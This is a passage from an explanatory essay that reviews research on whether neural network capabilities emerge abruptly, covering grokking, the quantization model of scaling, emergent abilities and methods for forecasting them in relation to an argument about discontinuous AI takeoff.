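This is the most careful test of the physicist's claim so far, and it partly succeeds. But its relevance to takeoff is limited because the network never changed size. Bi and colleagues varied p instead, because a wider or deeper network would be a different kind of system, while a larger p only enlarges the same task. They also measured each network at the end of training, so their result doesn't show how fast any network improves during training. It suggests that the amount of data needed to learn addition has a sharper threshold when the addition table is larger.

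In *Scaling and Renormalization in Neural Networks*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) do report results on training time, from a simpler network without attention. They trained it on addition 350 times in total, across seven values of p, and recorded when each run reached 50% accuracy on unseen pairs. The spread in these times, relative to their average, shrank roughly as p^(−0.71), so doubling p reduced it by about 39%. This could just mean that the jumps came at more consistent times. But the average accuracy curves also lined up when the researchers rescaled time by a similar factor, which suggests that the jumps themselves may have become sharper too.

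The researchers also estimated how the transition scales by merging units in pairs and seeing how the connections changed. The two sets of estimates agreed to within 10%. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because units in a network have no natural order, so the researchers had to construct one. Even in that order, the nearest units were only about twice as strongly coupled as the farthest. The network size was again fixed at 500 units.

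Wang (2026), in *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, varied the network's size from 81 to 2,001 weights. The task was to output 1 if exactly one of two inputs was 1. The network trained on all four possible cases, so there were no unseen cases to generalise to. Wang fed the training updates into an artificial web of links and measured how far each disturbance cascaded through it. Doubling the number of weights multiplied the largest cascade by about 1.9 before the network learned the task and by about 2.3 afterwards. The exponent relating cascade size to network size rose continuously during training, but it does not show whether larger networks learn more abruptly.

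### Grokking as a slowly settling glass

Some physicists think grokking resembles glass more than boiling water. A liquid that cools too fast to crystallise becomes glass, a disordered state that then settles very slowly. Zhang, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?*, compare memorising to the rapid cooling and generalising to the slow settling.

Researchers tested whether grokking is a first-order transition by estimating how many settings of a small transformer's weights produce each combination of training loss and accuracy on unseen cases. If it were, there should be a barrier between memorising and generalising, a range of combinations that very few settings produce. They found none. At a given low loss, the number of settings kept increasing from the memorised solutions to the general ones. The network still took a long time to generalise, probably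 because the loss was already so low that each training step changed little.

Zhang and colleagues then built a training method that adds random disturbances and steers the network away from loss levels it has already explored. A network trained this way learned addition modulo 67 in about 2,000 steps, with almost no delay between memorising and generalising. So the long delay in grokking may depend more on the training method than on the task. Their method is still a prototype, sensitive to its settings and unstable near the end of training.

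Zhang and colleagues conclude that grokking is not a first-order transition, which slightly overstates their evidence. They describe each network by only two numbers, and two sets of weights can have similar loss and accuracy but be far apart and separated by a barrier that the map doesn't show. They also trained on half of the addition table, which is above the threshold of about 40% that Bi and colleagues found. There could be both a sharp threshold in how much data a network needs and a slow, barrier-free drift once it has enough.

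### Bayesian and dynamical transitions

Singular learning theory, a mathematical theory of models in which many different weights give the same output, separates these two questions. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over all possible weights according to how well they explain the data. In a Bayesian phase transition, most of that probability moves from one region of weights to another when the number of examples reaches a critical value. A dynamical transition happens during ordinary training, when a network stays near one plateau for a while and then moves to another.

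The theory scores each region, approximately, by

n × L + λ × ln n

where n is the number of examples, L the best loss in the region and λ its "local learning coefficient", a measure of complexity. A lower score is better, and λ is lower when more of the nearby weights do almost as well as the best ones. Suppose region A has a loss of 0.10 and a λ of 10, while region B has a loss of 0.05 and a λ of 40. A is simpler and B more accurate. With 4,000 examples A leads by 49 points, and with 6,000 B leads by 39. They draw level at about 5,125. Because the probabilities depend exponentially on the scores, B's share goes from 10% to 90% over only about 100 examples.

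For this to happen, region B has to be more accurate and more complex. If it were more accurate and simpler, it would have the better score at every n, and there would be no switch. A dynamical transition doesn't require this. For example, the solution to the equation for two parts that depend on each other moves from one plateau to another, and the number of examples doesn't appear in the equation.

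When supporters of the theory proposed studying AI models through their phase transitions, a sceptic asked whether anyone had established such transitions outside toy networks. The sceptic accepted that S-shaped loss curves were common, but suspected that the one for induction heads came from interacting parts rather than a shift between competing regions. A supporter replied that nobody had yet established Bayesian transitions in a realistic network, but that there was good reason to expect them. Dynamical transitions are easier to find, but the plateaus may be indistinct in larger networks, so identifying a transition takes some interpretation.

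Researchers have since estimated λ while induction heads formed in a language model, and they found two changes where the loss curve seemed to show one. As previous-token heads began to form, the loss barely moved and the model became simpler. As the rest of the circuit then formed, the loss fell and the model became more complex. Only the second change trades higher complexity for lower loss, as a Bayesian transition requires. That makes such a transition plausible in this model, but the estimates don't show where the critical number of examples would be, and the model is tiny by current standards.

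### Would bigger networks change more abruptly?

Network size is the size that matters for the takeoff argument. Suppose a network with a million weights acquires a skill over 10% of a million-step run. If the transition sharpened with the number of weights as fast as Chen and colleagues' spread shrank with p, a network with a trillion weights would acquire the skill in about five steps. If the change were a crossover, the larger network would still take 100,000 steps. Sharpening at the faster rate would make step 2 of the argument much stronger, because large models would learn more abruptly than the small ones in which researchers have observed sudden learning.

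No experiment here shows that the change becomes sharper as the network grows. The tests that found sharpening enlarged the task and kept the network fixed. The one test that enlarged the network measured when a skill was learned. Larger Pythia models learned to copy numbers earlier on average, but this doesn't show that they learned over a shorter stretch of training. An S-shaped curve from one network can't distinguish a phase transition from a crossover, because both can produce one.

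Even a strict phase transition could be predictable. Water boils at a predictable temperature, and physicists use finite-size scaling to predict from small systems where large ones will change. Bi and colleagues estimated the threshold at 39% of the table using smaller primes, and larger primes moved the estimate by only about three points. If a dangerous ability had such a threshold, its developer might be able to locate it by training cheap small models, provided someone had thought to measure that ability.

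## What happens when many small jumps are added together?

A large model learns many skills in one training run, and its overall score adds them together. If their jumps come at different times, the total can improve smoothly even though no single skill does. Step 3 of the argument for a discontinuous takeoff is that the jumps do not average out, so general capability jumps too.

### Six digits and ten rules

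Nanda conjectures that a large model's smooth loss curve is the sum of many abrupt transitions. Suppose a model learns 1,000 equally important skills, each going from absent to complete within 1% of training. If the skills start at evenly spaced times, about ten are improving at any moment, and each 1% of training produces about 1% of the total improvement. If all 1,000 start together, the total improvement happens within a single 1% of training, as abruptly as it does for each skill.

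When one of Nanda's toy networks learned five-digit addition, the jumps for the six digits of the sum came at different times, so the total loss fell in several small steps. The order of the jumps varied between runs, although the first two digits usually came first. With fifteen-digit numbers there were sixteen separate jumps.

Another network read a list of numbers in which exactly one was 10 or more, and had to repeat that number at the end. It learned ten separate rules, such as "if 14 appeared earlier, answer 14". Each rule had its own jump, but all ten came at nearly the same time, so they largely merged into one drop. Nanda attributes this to the rules being equally hard to learn. For many jumps to add up to a smooth curve, the skills therefore have to differ enough in difficulty or usefulness for the model to learn them at different times.

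### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, worked out a mathematical version of this idea. They call each indivisible piece of knowledge or skill a quantum (plural quanta), and assume that a network either has it or lacks it. Some quanta are useful more often than others, and the network learns the most useful first. If k is a skill's place in that order, the chance that a randomly chosen example needs it is proportional to

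k^(−(α+1))

where α is a positive number. With α = 0.5, an example needs the second skill about 35% as often as the first, and the hundredth skill 0.1% as often.

Suppose each example needs exactly one skill, and learning that skill lowers the loss on the example from b to a. A network that has learned only the first n skills still has loss b on every example that needs a later one. Its remaining reducible loss is therefore (b − a) times the combined frequency of skills n + 1, n + 2 and so on. Since the frequency of skill k is proportional to k^(−(α+1)), that sum is roughly proportional to the area under this curve beyond n, which is n^(−α)/α. So the remaining loss is roughly proportional to n^(−α), a power law of the kind that scaling laws describe.

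The next skill has a frequency of about n^(−(α+1)) on the same scale. Dividing this by n^(−α)/α gives the share of the remaining loss that it removes:

share removed by the next skill ≈ α/n

With α = 0.5, this is 5% when the network has ten skills and 0.05% when it has a thousand. The network still learns each skill all at once, but after the first few, the steps are too small to see in the overall loss.

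Michaud and colleagues derive a scaling law for model size by assuming that every skill takes up the same number of weights, so a network ten times as large learns ten times as many skills. For data, they assume that learning each skill takes a fixed number of relevant examples, so rare skills require much more text. The remaining loss is then proportional to the amount of data raised to the power −α/(α+1). With α = 0.5, ten times as many weights would remove 68% of the remaining loss, and ten times as much data would remove 54%.

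### Parity puzzles and Pythia

Michaud and colleagues first tested the model on data built to fit it. They combined 500 versions of the parity task, each depending on a different set of three digits out of 100, and included a label identifying the version to solve. The frequencies of the versions followed a power law with α = 0.4. Networks learned each version abruptly, roughly in order of frequency, while their average loss followed a power law in the number of weights, training steps and examples.

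In *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026) trained a network on 64 parity tasks of equal difficulty and different frequencies to measure how much smoother the average can be. The drop in the average loss was 22.6 times as wide as the drop for the median task. They also varied α and the width of the network, and found that the loss fell with size at rates within 6% of the predicted exponents. The predictions for data were less accurate, with errors of 10–27%, and depended on which part of the curve they fitted.

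Because the researchers chose the tasks and their frequencies, these experiments show that many jumps can add up to a scaling law but leave open whether this happens in language models. Michaud and colleagues therefore recorded the loss of seven Pythia models on about 10 million tokens of ordinary text. Across the six smaller models, average loss followed a power law with an exponent of 0.083. The largest model did not fit, so they left it out when calculating the exponent.

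If each token depended on one skill, its loss would be high in models without the skill and low in models with it. Loss on some tokens did drop sharply at a single model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. Michaud and colleagues call the first kind "monogenic" and suggest that the others are "polygenic", meaning that they depend on many skills. This is plausible, but it makes their theory hard to refute, because a gradual curve for a token could come from either many small jumps or none.

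Michaud and colleagues also grouped tokens automatically by how the model would have to change its weights to predict them better. The groups' frequencies roughly followed a power law of the expected steepness, a result they call tentative. Later researchers have complained that groups found this way often don't match any skill a person can recognise.

A power law in the overall loss is weak evidence for discrete skills, because other theories also predict one. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) reviews several. Some of them, like the quantization model, assume a power law in the data. In these theories, the importance of the data's features follows a power law, but the network can learn each feature gradually.

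The skill-based view also makes a more specific prediction: when data are scarce, extra data should help large models more than small ones. If one dataset has enough examples to teach 2,000 skills and a larger one has enough to teach 4,000, a model with room for 1,000 skills learns 1,000 from either, while a model with room for 10,000 learns twice as many from the larger dataset. The best-known scaling formula, from a 2022 study of a model called Chinchilla, instead adds one term for model size and another for data, so extra data should help large and small models equally.

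Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, found that extra data did help larger models more. They trained models of five sizes, from 72 million to 1.4 billion weights, on repeated passes through 100 to 400 million tokens. A formula with a softened version of this bottleneck fitted the results better than either the Chinchilla formula or the quanta-based formula Michaud proposed in 2026. This supports the idea that size and data limit the same thing, though it doesn't show that the thing comes in discrete pieces.

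### Jumps under a smooth curve

If smooth loss curves hide jumps, researchers should be able to find the jumps by splitting up the loss. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra did this in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025), without deciding in advance which skills to look for. They tracked the loss on individual examples and grouped the examples whose loss changed at the same time.

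But one example can need two skills, so its loss may fall at two different times. Kangaslahti and colleagues therefore also split each change in loss by the direction in which the weights moved. They assumed that a skill depends on movement in a particular direction, and chose the directions in which the loss curved most sharply. If a small step moves the weights partly along direction A and partly along direction B, the change in loss is approximately the sum of the changes due to each part.

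They tried both methods on a model learning to add three-digit numbers. Grouping examples by their ordinary loss separated them by the position of the digit the model had to predict. The second method did this too, but it also picked out examples that involved carrying a 1 to the next column, which the first method did not. The second method also found recognisable groups in a model of English.

These results are good evidence that an overall loss curve hides a lot of structure, but weaker evidence that the hidden changes are abrupt. Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve's change speeds up most, and even a curve that changes gradually has such a moment.

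The jumps average out only if they are also spread over time. *What Do Language Models Learn and When?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) recorded when models with 410 million to 13 billion weights first got at least 80% of the questions right on each of 53 simple tasks and 38 combinations of them. One simple task was to turn "run" into "running", and one combination was to turn it into "RUNNING".

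The models learned the tasks in similar orders, even when they came from different developers and had trained on different data. Across 45 pairs of models, the average rank correlation was 0.81, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Copying came first, followed by simple changes to words. Multi-step arithmetic and the harder reasoning tasks came late. The agreement was much weaker when the researchers recorded the point at which a model reached a given fraction of its own best score, but by that measure a weak model can count as having learned a task it barely performs.

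Nanda's conjecture requires this spread. But the study cannot show whether each skill arrived abruptly, because the models were saved about every 20 billion tokens of training, an interval several times the length of the whole induction-head transition.

### When skills arrive together

Averages are smooth when the things being averaged vary independently. Suppose there are m skills, and a model has a 50% chance of having learned each by a certain point in training. If every pair of skills has a correlation of r, the standard deviation of the share learned is

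√(¼ × (1/m + (1 − 1/m) × r))

Suppose each skill has a 50% chance of having been learned by a given point in training. With 10,000 independent skills, the standard deviation of the share learned is 0.5 percentage points, so nearly every run will have learned between 49% and 51% of them. If each pair of skills has a correlation of only 0.04, the standard deviation is about 10 points. Increasing the number of skills to a million would reduce the standard deviation to 0.05 points if they were independent, but would leave it at about 10 points if they were correlated.

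A shared prerequisite can produce this correlation. Suppose a fifth of the skills depend on the same prerequisite, and the model learns all of them as soon as it learns that prerequisite, which has a 50% chance of having happened by this point. Any two skills in that fifth are perfectly correlated, and all other pairs are independent. The average correlation is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, and each run has a jump of 20 percentage points when the model learns the prerequisite.

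But the same correlation could arise if some runs learned everything a little faster than others, in which case no run would have a jump. For step 3, knowing what makes skills appear at the same time is therefore more useful than knowing how strongly they are correlated.

*Physics of Skill Learning* (Liu, Liu et al., 2025) describes a "domino effect", in which a network starts to learn one skill quickly only when it has finished learning another. In one experiment, a network trained on two unrelated parity tasks, one of which appeared ten times as often as the other. The rarer task took only about twice as long to learn, rather than the ten times as long that its frequency might suggest, and most of the progress on it came after the network had learned the common one.

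Their explanation is that skills compete for the network's weights. Some training methods adjust every weight by about the same amount and use the examples only to determine whether each weight goes up or down. The common skill initially determines the direction for almost every weight. Once the network has learned the common skill, that skill stops affecting the adjustments, and the rarer skill determines their direction instead.

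They reduce this to a simple equation. If pᵢ is the frequency of skill i and uᵢ the part of it that the network has still to learn, then uᵢ falls at a rate proportional to

pᵢuᵢ ÷ (p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + …)

with an extra constant in the denominator for wasted effort. Suppose nothing is wasted and one skill makes up 90% of the examples and another 10%. When the network has learned 90% of the common skill, it has learned only 23% of the rare one. It reaches 90% of the rare skill after about 1.7 times as long as it took to reach that level on the common one.

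When the domino effect leads a network to learn skills one after another, their jumps happen at different times, which helps them average out. For the total to jump, learning one skill would have to trigger many others at once. In simulations with many skills, the domino effect was clear only for the first few, and only when the skills' frequencies differed greatly. Other skills improved more smoothly.

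In *A Percolation Model of Emergence*, Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) produced a case where one discovery by a model helped it with several tasks. They invented a language with a simple grammar and rules about which words belong together, so that a man can walk but a telephone can't. A small transformer had to write sentences in this language, unscramble them, and write sentences containing given words.

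The model learned the grammar in about 100 training steps. Around step 1,000, it went from almost never matching verbs with suitable subjects and objects to doing so perfectly, and the loss on all three tasks dropped. Shortly afterwards, the model suddenly improved at unscrambling sentences and at using given words, because both tasks depend on knowing which words fit together.

This jump was still visible in the total loss, although it looked smoother there than in each task's loss. The experiment had only three tasks, all governed by the same few rules, so a single rule could make a large difference to the total. In ordinary text, most rules matter to a much smaller share of the tokens.

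### How scattered facts join up

The word "percolation" in the paper's title refers to a later stage, in which the model learned which descriptions fit which things. Suppose it was trained on examples showing that a man can be stoic, that a man can walk and that a lawyer can walk. It can link "lawyer" to "stoic" through "walk" and "man", and infer that a lawyer can be stoic, even if the two words never appeared together in its training data.

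Percolation theory describes when such links join up. With few known pairs, the words form many small clusters, and the model can infer little. Beyond a threshold, one cluster grows to include a large share of the words. For E things and K properties, the threshold is about √(E × K) random pairs. In the main experiment, each of ten categories had 90 things and 1,800 properties, so the threshold for each category was about 400 of 162,000 possible pairs.

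The rise beyond the threshold is fast. The standard formula for random networks gives these figures when a category has 1,000 things and 1,000 properties:

| Known pairs | Share of words in the largest cluster | Share of possible pairs the cluster covers |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | close to 0% | close to 0% |
| 1,100 | 18% | 3% |
| 1,500 | 58% | 34% |
| 2,000 | 80% | 63% |

When the number of known facts doubles, a learner that follows every link thus goes from inferring almost nothing to inferring most of the facts about the category. Physicists call this a continuous transition because the largest cluster grows from nothing instead of starting at a large size.

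The theory predicts that the threshold rises with the square root of the number of properties, so four times as many properties would require twice as many known pairs. Lubana and colleagues report that the theory predicted how the change in their model shifted when they added properties. But the change was modest. Performance on descriptions went from nearly flat to rising steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data, and reached about 30–35%. Percolation explains why the curve turned upwards there, but the sharpest jump in the experiment came from the earlier rule about verbs.

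### Tasks that need every skill

The quantization model adds up the benefits of separate skills. Many useful tasks instead require a whole set of skills to work together, and their chances of success multiply. If a task needs 50 skills and each fails independently, the results are:

| Reliability of each skill | Chance that all 50 work |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8% |
| 98% | 36% |
| 99% | 60% |
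| 99.9% | 95% |

If a task needs about 50 skills and each goes from 90% to 99% reliability, success on the task goes from about one attempt in 200 to three in five, even though no individual skill jumps. Averaging over many tasks does not smooth out this rise if they all need about 50 skills of similar reliability, because they all start to succeed at around the same time.

How sudden this rise is depends on the horizontal axis. Raising the success rate from 90% to 99% means cutting the failure rate by a factor of ten. If every tenfold increase in compute halved the failure rate, this would take about 2,000 times as much compute. The rise in the table would then stretch over several generations of models.

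The quantization model gives a similar answer if a network either has or lacks each skill, and a task needs each skill as often as ordinary text does. To go from 90% of the skills a task calls for to 99%, the network must learn 10^(1/α) times as many skills in total, which is 100 times as many if α = 0.5. With the α of 0.083 measured in Pythia, it is about a trillion times as many, which suggests that how often a skill helps to predict text is a poor guide to how often people's tasks need it.

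Failures also may not be independent. If a model tends to fail at several skills on the same attempts, for example because it misread the instructions, its chance of completing the task when each skill is 90% reliable is higher than 0.5%, and the later rise is less steep.

### Which case does general capability resemble?

Induction heads are a real example of a jump that remains visible after averaging, since their formation caused the one bump that can be seen in the training loss. Copying earlier text helps predict a large share of all tokens, and Nanda notes that a model's induction heads form at about the same time. The bump also came very early, which fits the quantization model's prediction that only the first few skills affect the loss enough to see.

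There is a general reason to expect widely useful skills to come early. By the reasoning of Minniti and colleagues, the time a network needs to learn a skill is roughly proportional to

difficulty ÷ frequency of use

where the difficulty depends on what the network already knows. A skill that many tasks share comes up often, so a network should learn it while it is still weak at almost everything else. Most later skills would be specialised ones, with little effect on the whole. The order in which language models learned the tasks of Liu, Sun and colleagues is broadly consistent with this, since copying came first.

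The exception would be a skill that is widely useful but very hard. If a skill needed in 10% of examples were 10,000 times as difficult as one needed in only 0.001%, a network would learn both equally late. Learning the harder skill could then improve many abilities at once, like planning in the earlier example of twenty jobs.

Such a skill would also have to be hard to do without, and networks often learn a task without first learning an apparent prerequisite. In 54 of the 76 cases of combined tasks that Liu, Sun and colleagues examined, the model learned the combination no earlier than its parts, as expected. In 19 cases it learned the combination before one of the parts, and in three before both. Minniti and colleagues could control the order in their parity networks by changing how common the combined tasks were. The network learned the simpler tasks first when the combined tasks that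 built on them were only slightly more common, but it usually learned the combined tasks first, apparently by a more direct route, when they were five times as common.

Models that are good at one thing tend to be good at others. A 2023 analysis by Burnell and colleagues, cited by Liu, Sun and colleagues, found that three underlying factors accounted for much of the variation in the scores of 29 language models on 27 tasks. Larger models with more training are better at most things, which would be enough to produce these correlations, so they don't show that general capability depends on a few shared skills that could jump.

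For these reasons, averaging is the better default assumption for a model's general capability during training. The smooth loss curve supports this less than it seems to, because the loss weights each skill by how much it helps to predict text. In the quantization model with α = 0.5, the ten-thousandth skill removes 0.005% of the remaining loss, however much it affects the model's ability to help or harm people. A better test would be to run hundreds of varied tasks on copies of a large model saved at short intervals during training. If a late general skill arrived suddenly, scores on many unrelated tasks would rise between the same two copies, long after the model's induction heads had formed.

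## Do capabilities jump as models are scaled up?

Most of the jumps described so far happened within a training run. The usual evidence for step 2 of the argument, that large models gain skills abruptly, comes from comparing finished models of different sizes. These comparisons are also relevant to how much warning people would get, because a developer can test small models before paying for a large one.

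### Three-digit sums and word meanings

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) lists dozens of apparent jumps. It calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' scores would not have predicted it. On a graph, the scores stay near chance up to some model size and then rise well above chance.

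One of their examples is adding and subtracting three-digit numbers. GPT-3 models scored close to zero until the version with 13 billion weights, which took about 2.3 × 10²² arithmetic operations to train. Another is Word in Context, a test of whether a word means the same thing in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing, and its developers suggested that the model's design might be the problem. Google's PaLM later did clearly better than chance with the same basic design, but only at 540 billion weights and 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. The next smaller PaLM used about an eighth as much compute, so the graph can't show how steep the rise was between them.

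These thresholds can differ between models. On 14 tasks in BIG-Bench, a version of PaLM with 62 billion weights beat chance, while GPT-3 and another Google model, LaMDA, did not, although both were more than twice its size. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data and differences in design as possible reasons. An ability that first appears in a huge model may therefore later appear in a much smaller one.

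Wei and colleagues also found that on six BIG-Bench tasks with apparent jumps, the loss on the right answers was already falling in small models whose scores were still near chance. They thought scoring without partial credit could explain some of the jumps but not all, because jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tests.

### Giving partial credit

*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that many of the jumps in capability came from how the tasks were scored. For example, a sum usually counts as right only if every digit is right. If a model's accuracy on each digit rises from 60% to 90%, its accuracy on five-digit answers rises from 8% to 59%, while the average number of wrong digits falls only from 2 to 0.5.

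"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether apparent jumps in capability depend on how answers are scored. Four GPT-3 models multiplied two-digit numbers and added four-digit numbers. When an answer had to be entirely right, the largest model seemed to jump ahead on the longer answers. The researchers then rescored the same answers by edit distance, the number of digits to insert, delete or replace to correct each one. By this measure, the models improved smoothly with size.

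They also asked the models many more questions. A model that gets one sum in a thousand right has about a 90% chance of scoring zero on a test of 100 sums, so a short test can miss a weak ability. On the longer test, every model did better than chance, even when only fully correct answers counted.

Schaeffer and colleagues showed that scoring alone can produce an apparent jump in the abilities of networks that work with pictures. One set of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, and their average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. But when the researchers counted only the pictures whose error was below a chosen cutoff, the larger networks appeared to gain the ability suddenly. They also produced a jump in networks that recognised handwritten characters, by giving credit only when a network got several characters in a row right.

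These experiments show that a jump on a graph need not reflect a jump in the model, but they don't show which of the published jumps arose this way. To investigate that, the researchers turned to BIG-Bench, where over 92% of the emergent abilities on Wei's list appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point if the model ranks the correct option highest in a multiple-choice question. The percentage would be more convincing alongside the share of all BIG-Bench results that use these rules, because if the rules are very common, they would account for many of the jumps anyway.

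Some of the jumps may also be due to chance. BIG-Bench has at least 220 tasks, about 40 scoring rules per task and about ten families of models, so there are some 88,000 combinations in which a striking graph could turn up by luck. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote only that some claimed emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and that large models might still have real ones.

A measure that improves smoothly is good evidence of gradual progress only if it tracks the skill in question. For example, a model can reduce the edit distance between its answers and the correct ones by learning how many digits an answer should have, before it learns anything about addition.

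### A threshold in the loss

Multiple-choice tests are good for finding jumps that survive a change of scoring, because researchers can read off the probability a model gives to each option. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) did this in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, testing three models of 1.5, 6 and 32 billion weights throughout training. They plotted scores against pretraining loss rather than model size.

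On each of 12 tests, the three models followed nearly the same curve of score against loss, so a small model that had trained for longer did as well as a larger one with the same loss. On eight tests, scores improved steadily from the start. On the other four, all three models stayed at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then began to improve. These four were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects; a Chinese equivalent of MMLU; GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems; and a Chinese translation of GSM8K. Because the four tests form two similar pairs, their shared threshold is less of a coincidence than it would be for four unrelated tests.

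The threshold on the two exams remained when the researchers replaced accuracy with the average probability of the right answer. It also remained, less obviously, with the Brier score, one of the gradual measures that Schaeffer and colleagues had used. For each question, this adds up the squared differences between the model's probabilities and the ideal ones, which are 1 for the right option and 0 for the rest. With four options, an even guess scores

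(1 − 0.25)² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75

Lower scores are better. A model that puts all its confidence in a randomly chosen option averages 1.5, and it could halve that to 0.75 just by spreading its confidence evenly across the options. Du and colleagues' models improved before they reached the threshold, but they scored no better than 0.75.

Scores stay flat until models reach the threshold, then climb gradually rather than jump. A forecaster who had seen only the flat part could not have known that the climb was coming, but someone testing models at short intervals would have seen it begin. The loss threshold of 2.2 applies only to this mixture of training text and this tokenization, so nobody can tell from another model's loss which side of the threshold it is on.

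### When luck decides

Whether a small Pythia model learned to copy numbers depended partly on its random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training data. A graph of scores against size usually has only one model at each size, so it can show a jump even if the probability of learning the skill rose gradually. Suppose a developer trains ten models at each of five sizes, changing only the seed among models of the same size. Models that learn the skill score 90%, and the others score 5%.

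| Size | Models that learn the skill | Typical score | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 10 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 2 of 10 | 5% | 22% |
| 3 | 4 of 10 | 5% | 39% |
| 4 | 8 of 10 | 90% | 73% |
| 5 | 10 of 10 | 90% | 90% |

The average score rises steadily, but the individual scores are bimodal, meaning they fall into two clusters. None of the fifty models scored between 5% and 90%.

Now suppose the developer trains only one model at each size. If the table gives the true odds, the jump has a 38% chance of appearing at size 4, 26% at size 3, 10% at size 5 and 6% at size 2. In the remaining 20% of cases, a larger model fails after a smaller one succeeded. The developer would see a real difference between two models but could easily misjudge how large a model must be to succeed.

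In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using 200 random seeds at each model size. At many sizes, some networks could add the longer numbers and others could not. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped, while the average rose more smoothly.

The clusters also appeared in a continuous measure, the loss on the worst digit of each answer, so they did not come from all-or-nothing scoring.

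The performance of the best networks did change abruptly with size. No single-layer network managed the longer sums, however wide it was, but some networks did very well once they had three layers. The typical network succeeded only at a larger size. A skill can therefore become possible well before it becomes likely, and a developer who trains only one model at each size will probably miss the difference.

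Training a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues instead took Alibaba's Qwen2.5 language models and replaced the last attention layer and the output layer with random weights. They then trained the models further on a mixture of news and MMLU questions, and repeated this with 80 seeds. When 10% of the mixture was MMLU questions, the versions with 0.5 billion weights scored either near 0% or at least 25%, while those with 1.5 billion weights all scored around 25% or more.

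Since guessing gives 25%, the split was mainly between models that had learned to answer in the required format and models that had not. Learning the format is less impressive than having the knowledge MMLU is meant to test. But the split was also clear in the loss on the answers, and the researchers calculated that a single cluster would produce such a pattern less than one time in a thousand.

The models' overall training loss, by contrast, formed one smooth cluster. Models can therefore differ sharply in one skill but hardly at all in general prediction, which is what we would expect if jumps in separate skills averaged out. This supports step 2 of the argument but counts against step 3.

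### From loss to test scores

If a model's loss is predictable and its test scores follow from its loss, a developer should be able to forecast the scores. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) checked how often this works, using another team's published results on 46 tasks. Scores on only 18 of them (39%) improved along a smooth curve that a simple formula could describe.

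The other 28 tasks fell into five irregular groups, only one of which consisted of sudden improvements. In the other groups, larger models did worse, got better and then worse, or had scores that were noisy or showed no trend. The figure is therefore evidence that forecasting is hard, but it provides little evidence of how common jumps are.

The pattern also depended on details of the experiment. On one test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one team's models but improved smoothly in another's. The teams used some of the same training text but different model designs and numbers of answer options. A single irregular curve is therefore poor evidence about a skill itself.

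Newer methods have reduced the errors. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) proposes a formula that predicts test accuracy from training compute without first estimating the loss. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) instead uses a neural network, trained on other models' past scores, to predict how a new model's scores will develop. The network's average error on 66 tasks was 2.0 percentage points, compared with 3.6 for a standard S-shaped formula. A low average could still include a large error on the one task where a model jumps.

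### Forecasting from models that still fail

Abilities that no existing model has are the hardest to predict. In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used fine-tuning to get information from models that still score at chance. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further on examples of one task. They found that fine-tuned models begin to improve on a task at a higher loss than models that only see a few examples in the prompt. The more examples they used for fine-tuning, the higher the loss at which improvement began.

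Their forecast works backwards from this. They fine-tuned many saved copies of a model with 3 billion weights on different numbers of examples, D, and fitted the loss at which improvement begins to the formula

k × (log D)^α + C

They then reduced D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt, which gave an estimate of how low the loss must fall before a model can do the task without fine-tuning. They checked the estimate against models with 7 and 13 billion weights.

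The estimate was within 0.1 of the true loss on all four tests they tried. They then left out the better copies to see how early they could have forecast successfully.

| Test | How much more compute the first successful model used |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
| CommonsenseQA | 1.9 times |

If the compute used in the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, these ranges give about five months to a year of warning. Forecasts from weaker models often failed. On GSM8K, one forecast failed even though a forecast from a weaker model had succeeded, which the researchers attributed to noise.

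An error of 0.1 in the loss can also mean a large error in model size. Snell and colleagues applied their method to APPS, a difficult programming test on which all three sizes of Meta's LLaMA 2 scored below 0.2%. They estimated that models would begin to succeed at a loss about 0.15 lower than that of the largest model, which has 70 billion weights. They estimated that reaching that loss would take about 325 billion weights, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the forecast because that would have required a much larger LLaMA 2 trained on the same data.

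van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, have since forecast much further ahead. They make a test easier by giving the model hints, such as the first part of a worked solution or a solution with some of its words hidden. With enough help, even small models get some questions right, and their scores rise smoothly as the hints increase. The researchers fit one S-shaped formula to the effects of size and hints together, then set the hints to zero to predict how larger models will do unaided.

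They tried this on Delphi, a series of models trained with up to 10²³ operations. On GSM8K, scores without hints stayed close to zero until about 10²² operations. Using only models trained with 10²⁰ operations or fewer, they predicted the largest model's score of 25.9% to within three percentage points. A standard formula was off by 13 points using the same models, and by 12 points when models trained with 10²² operations were included.

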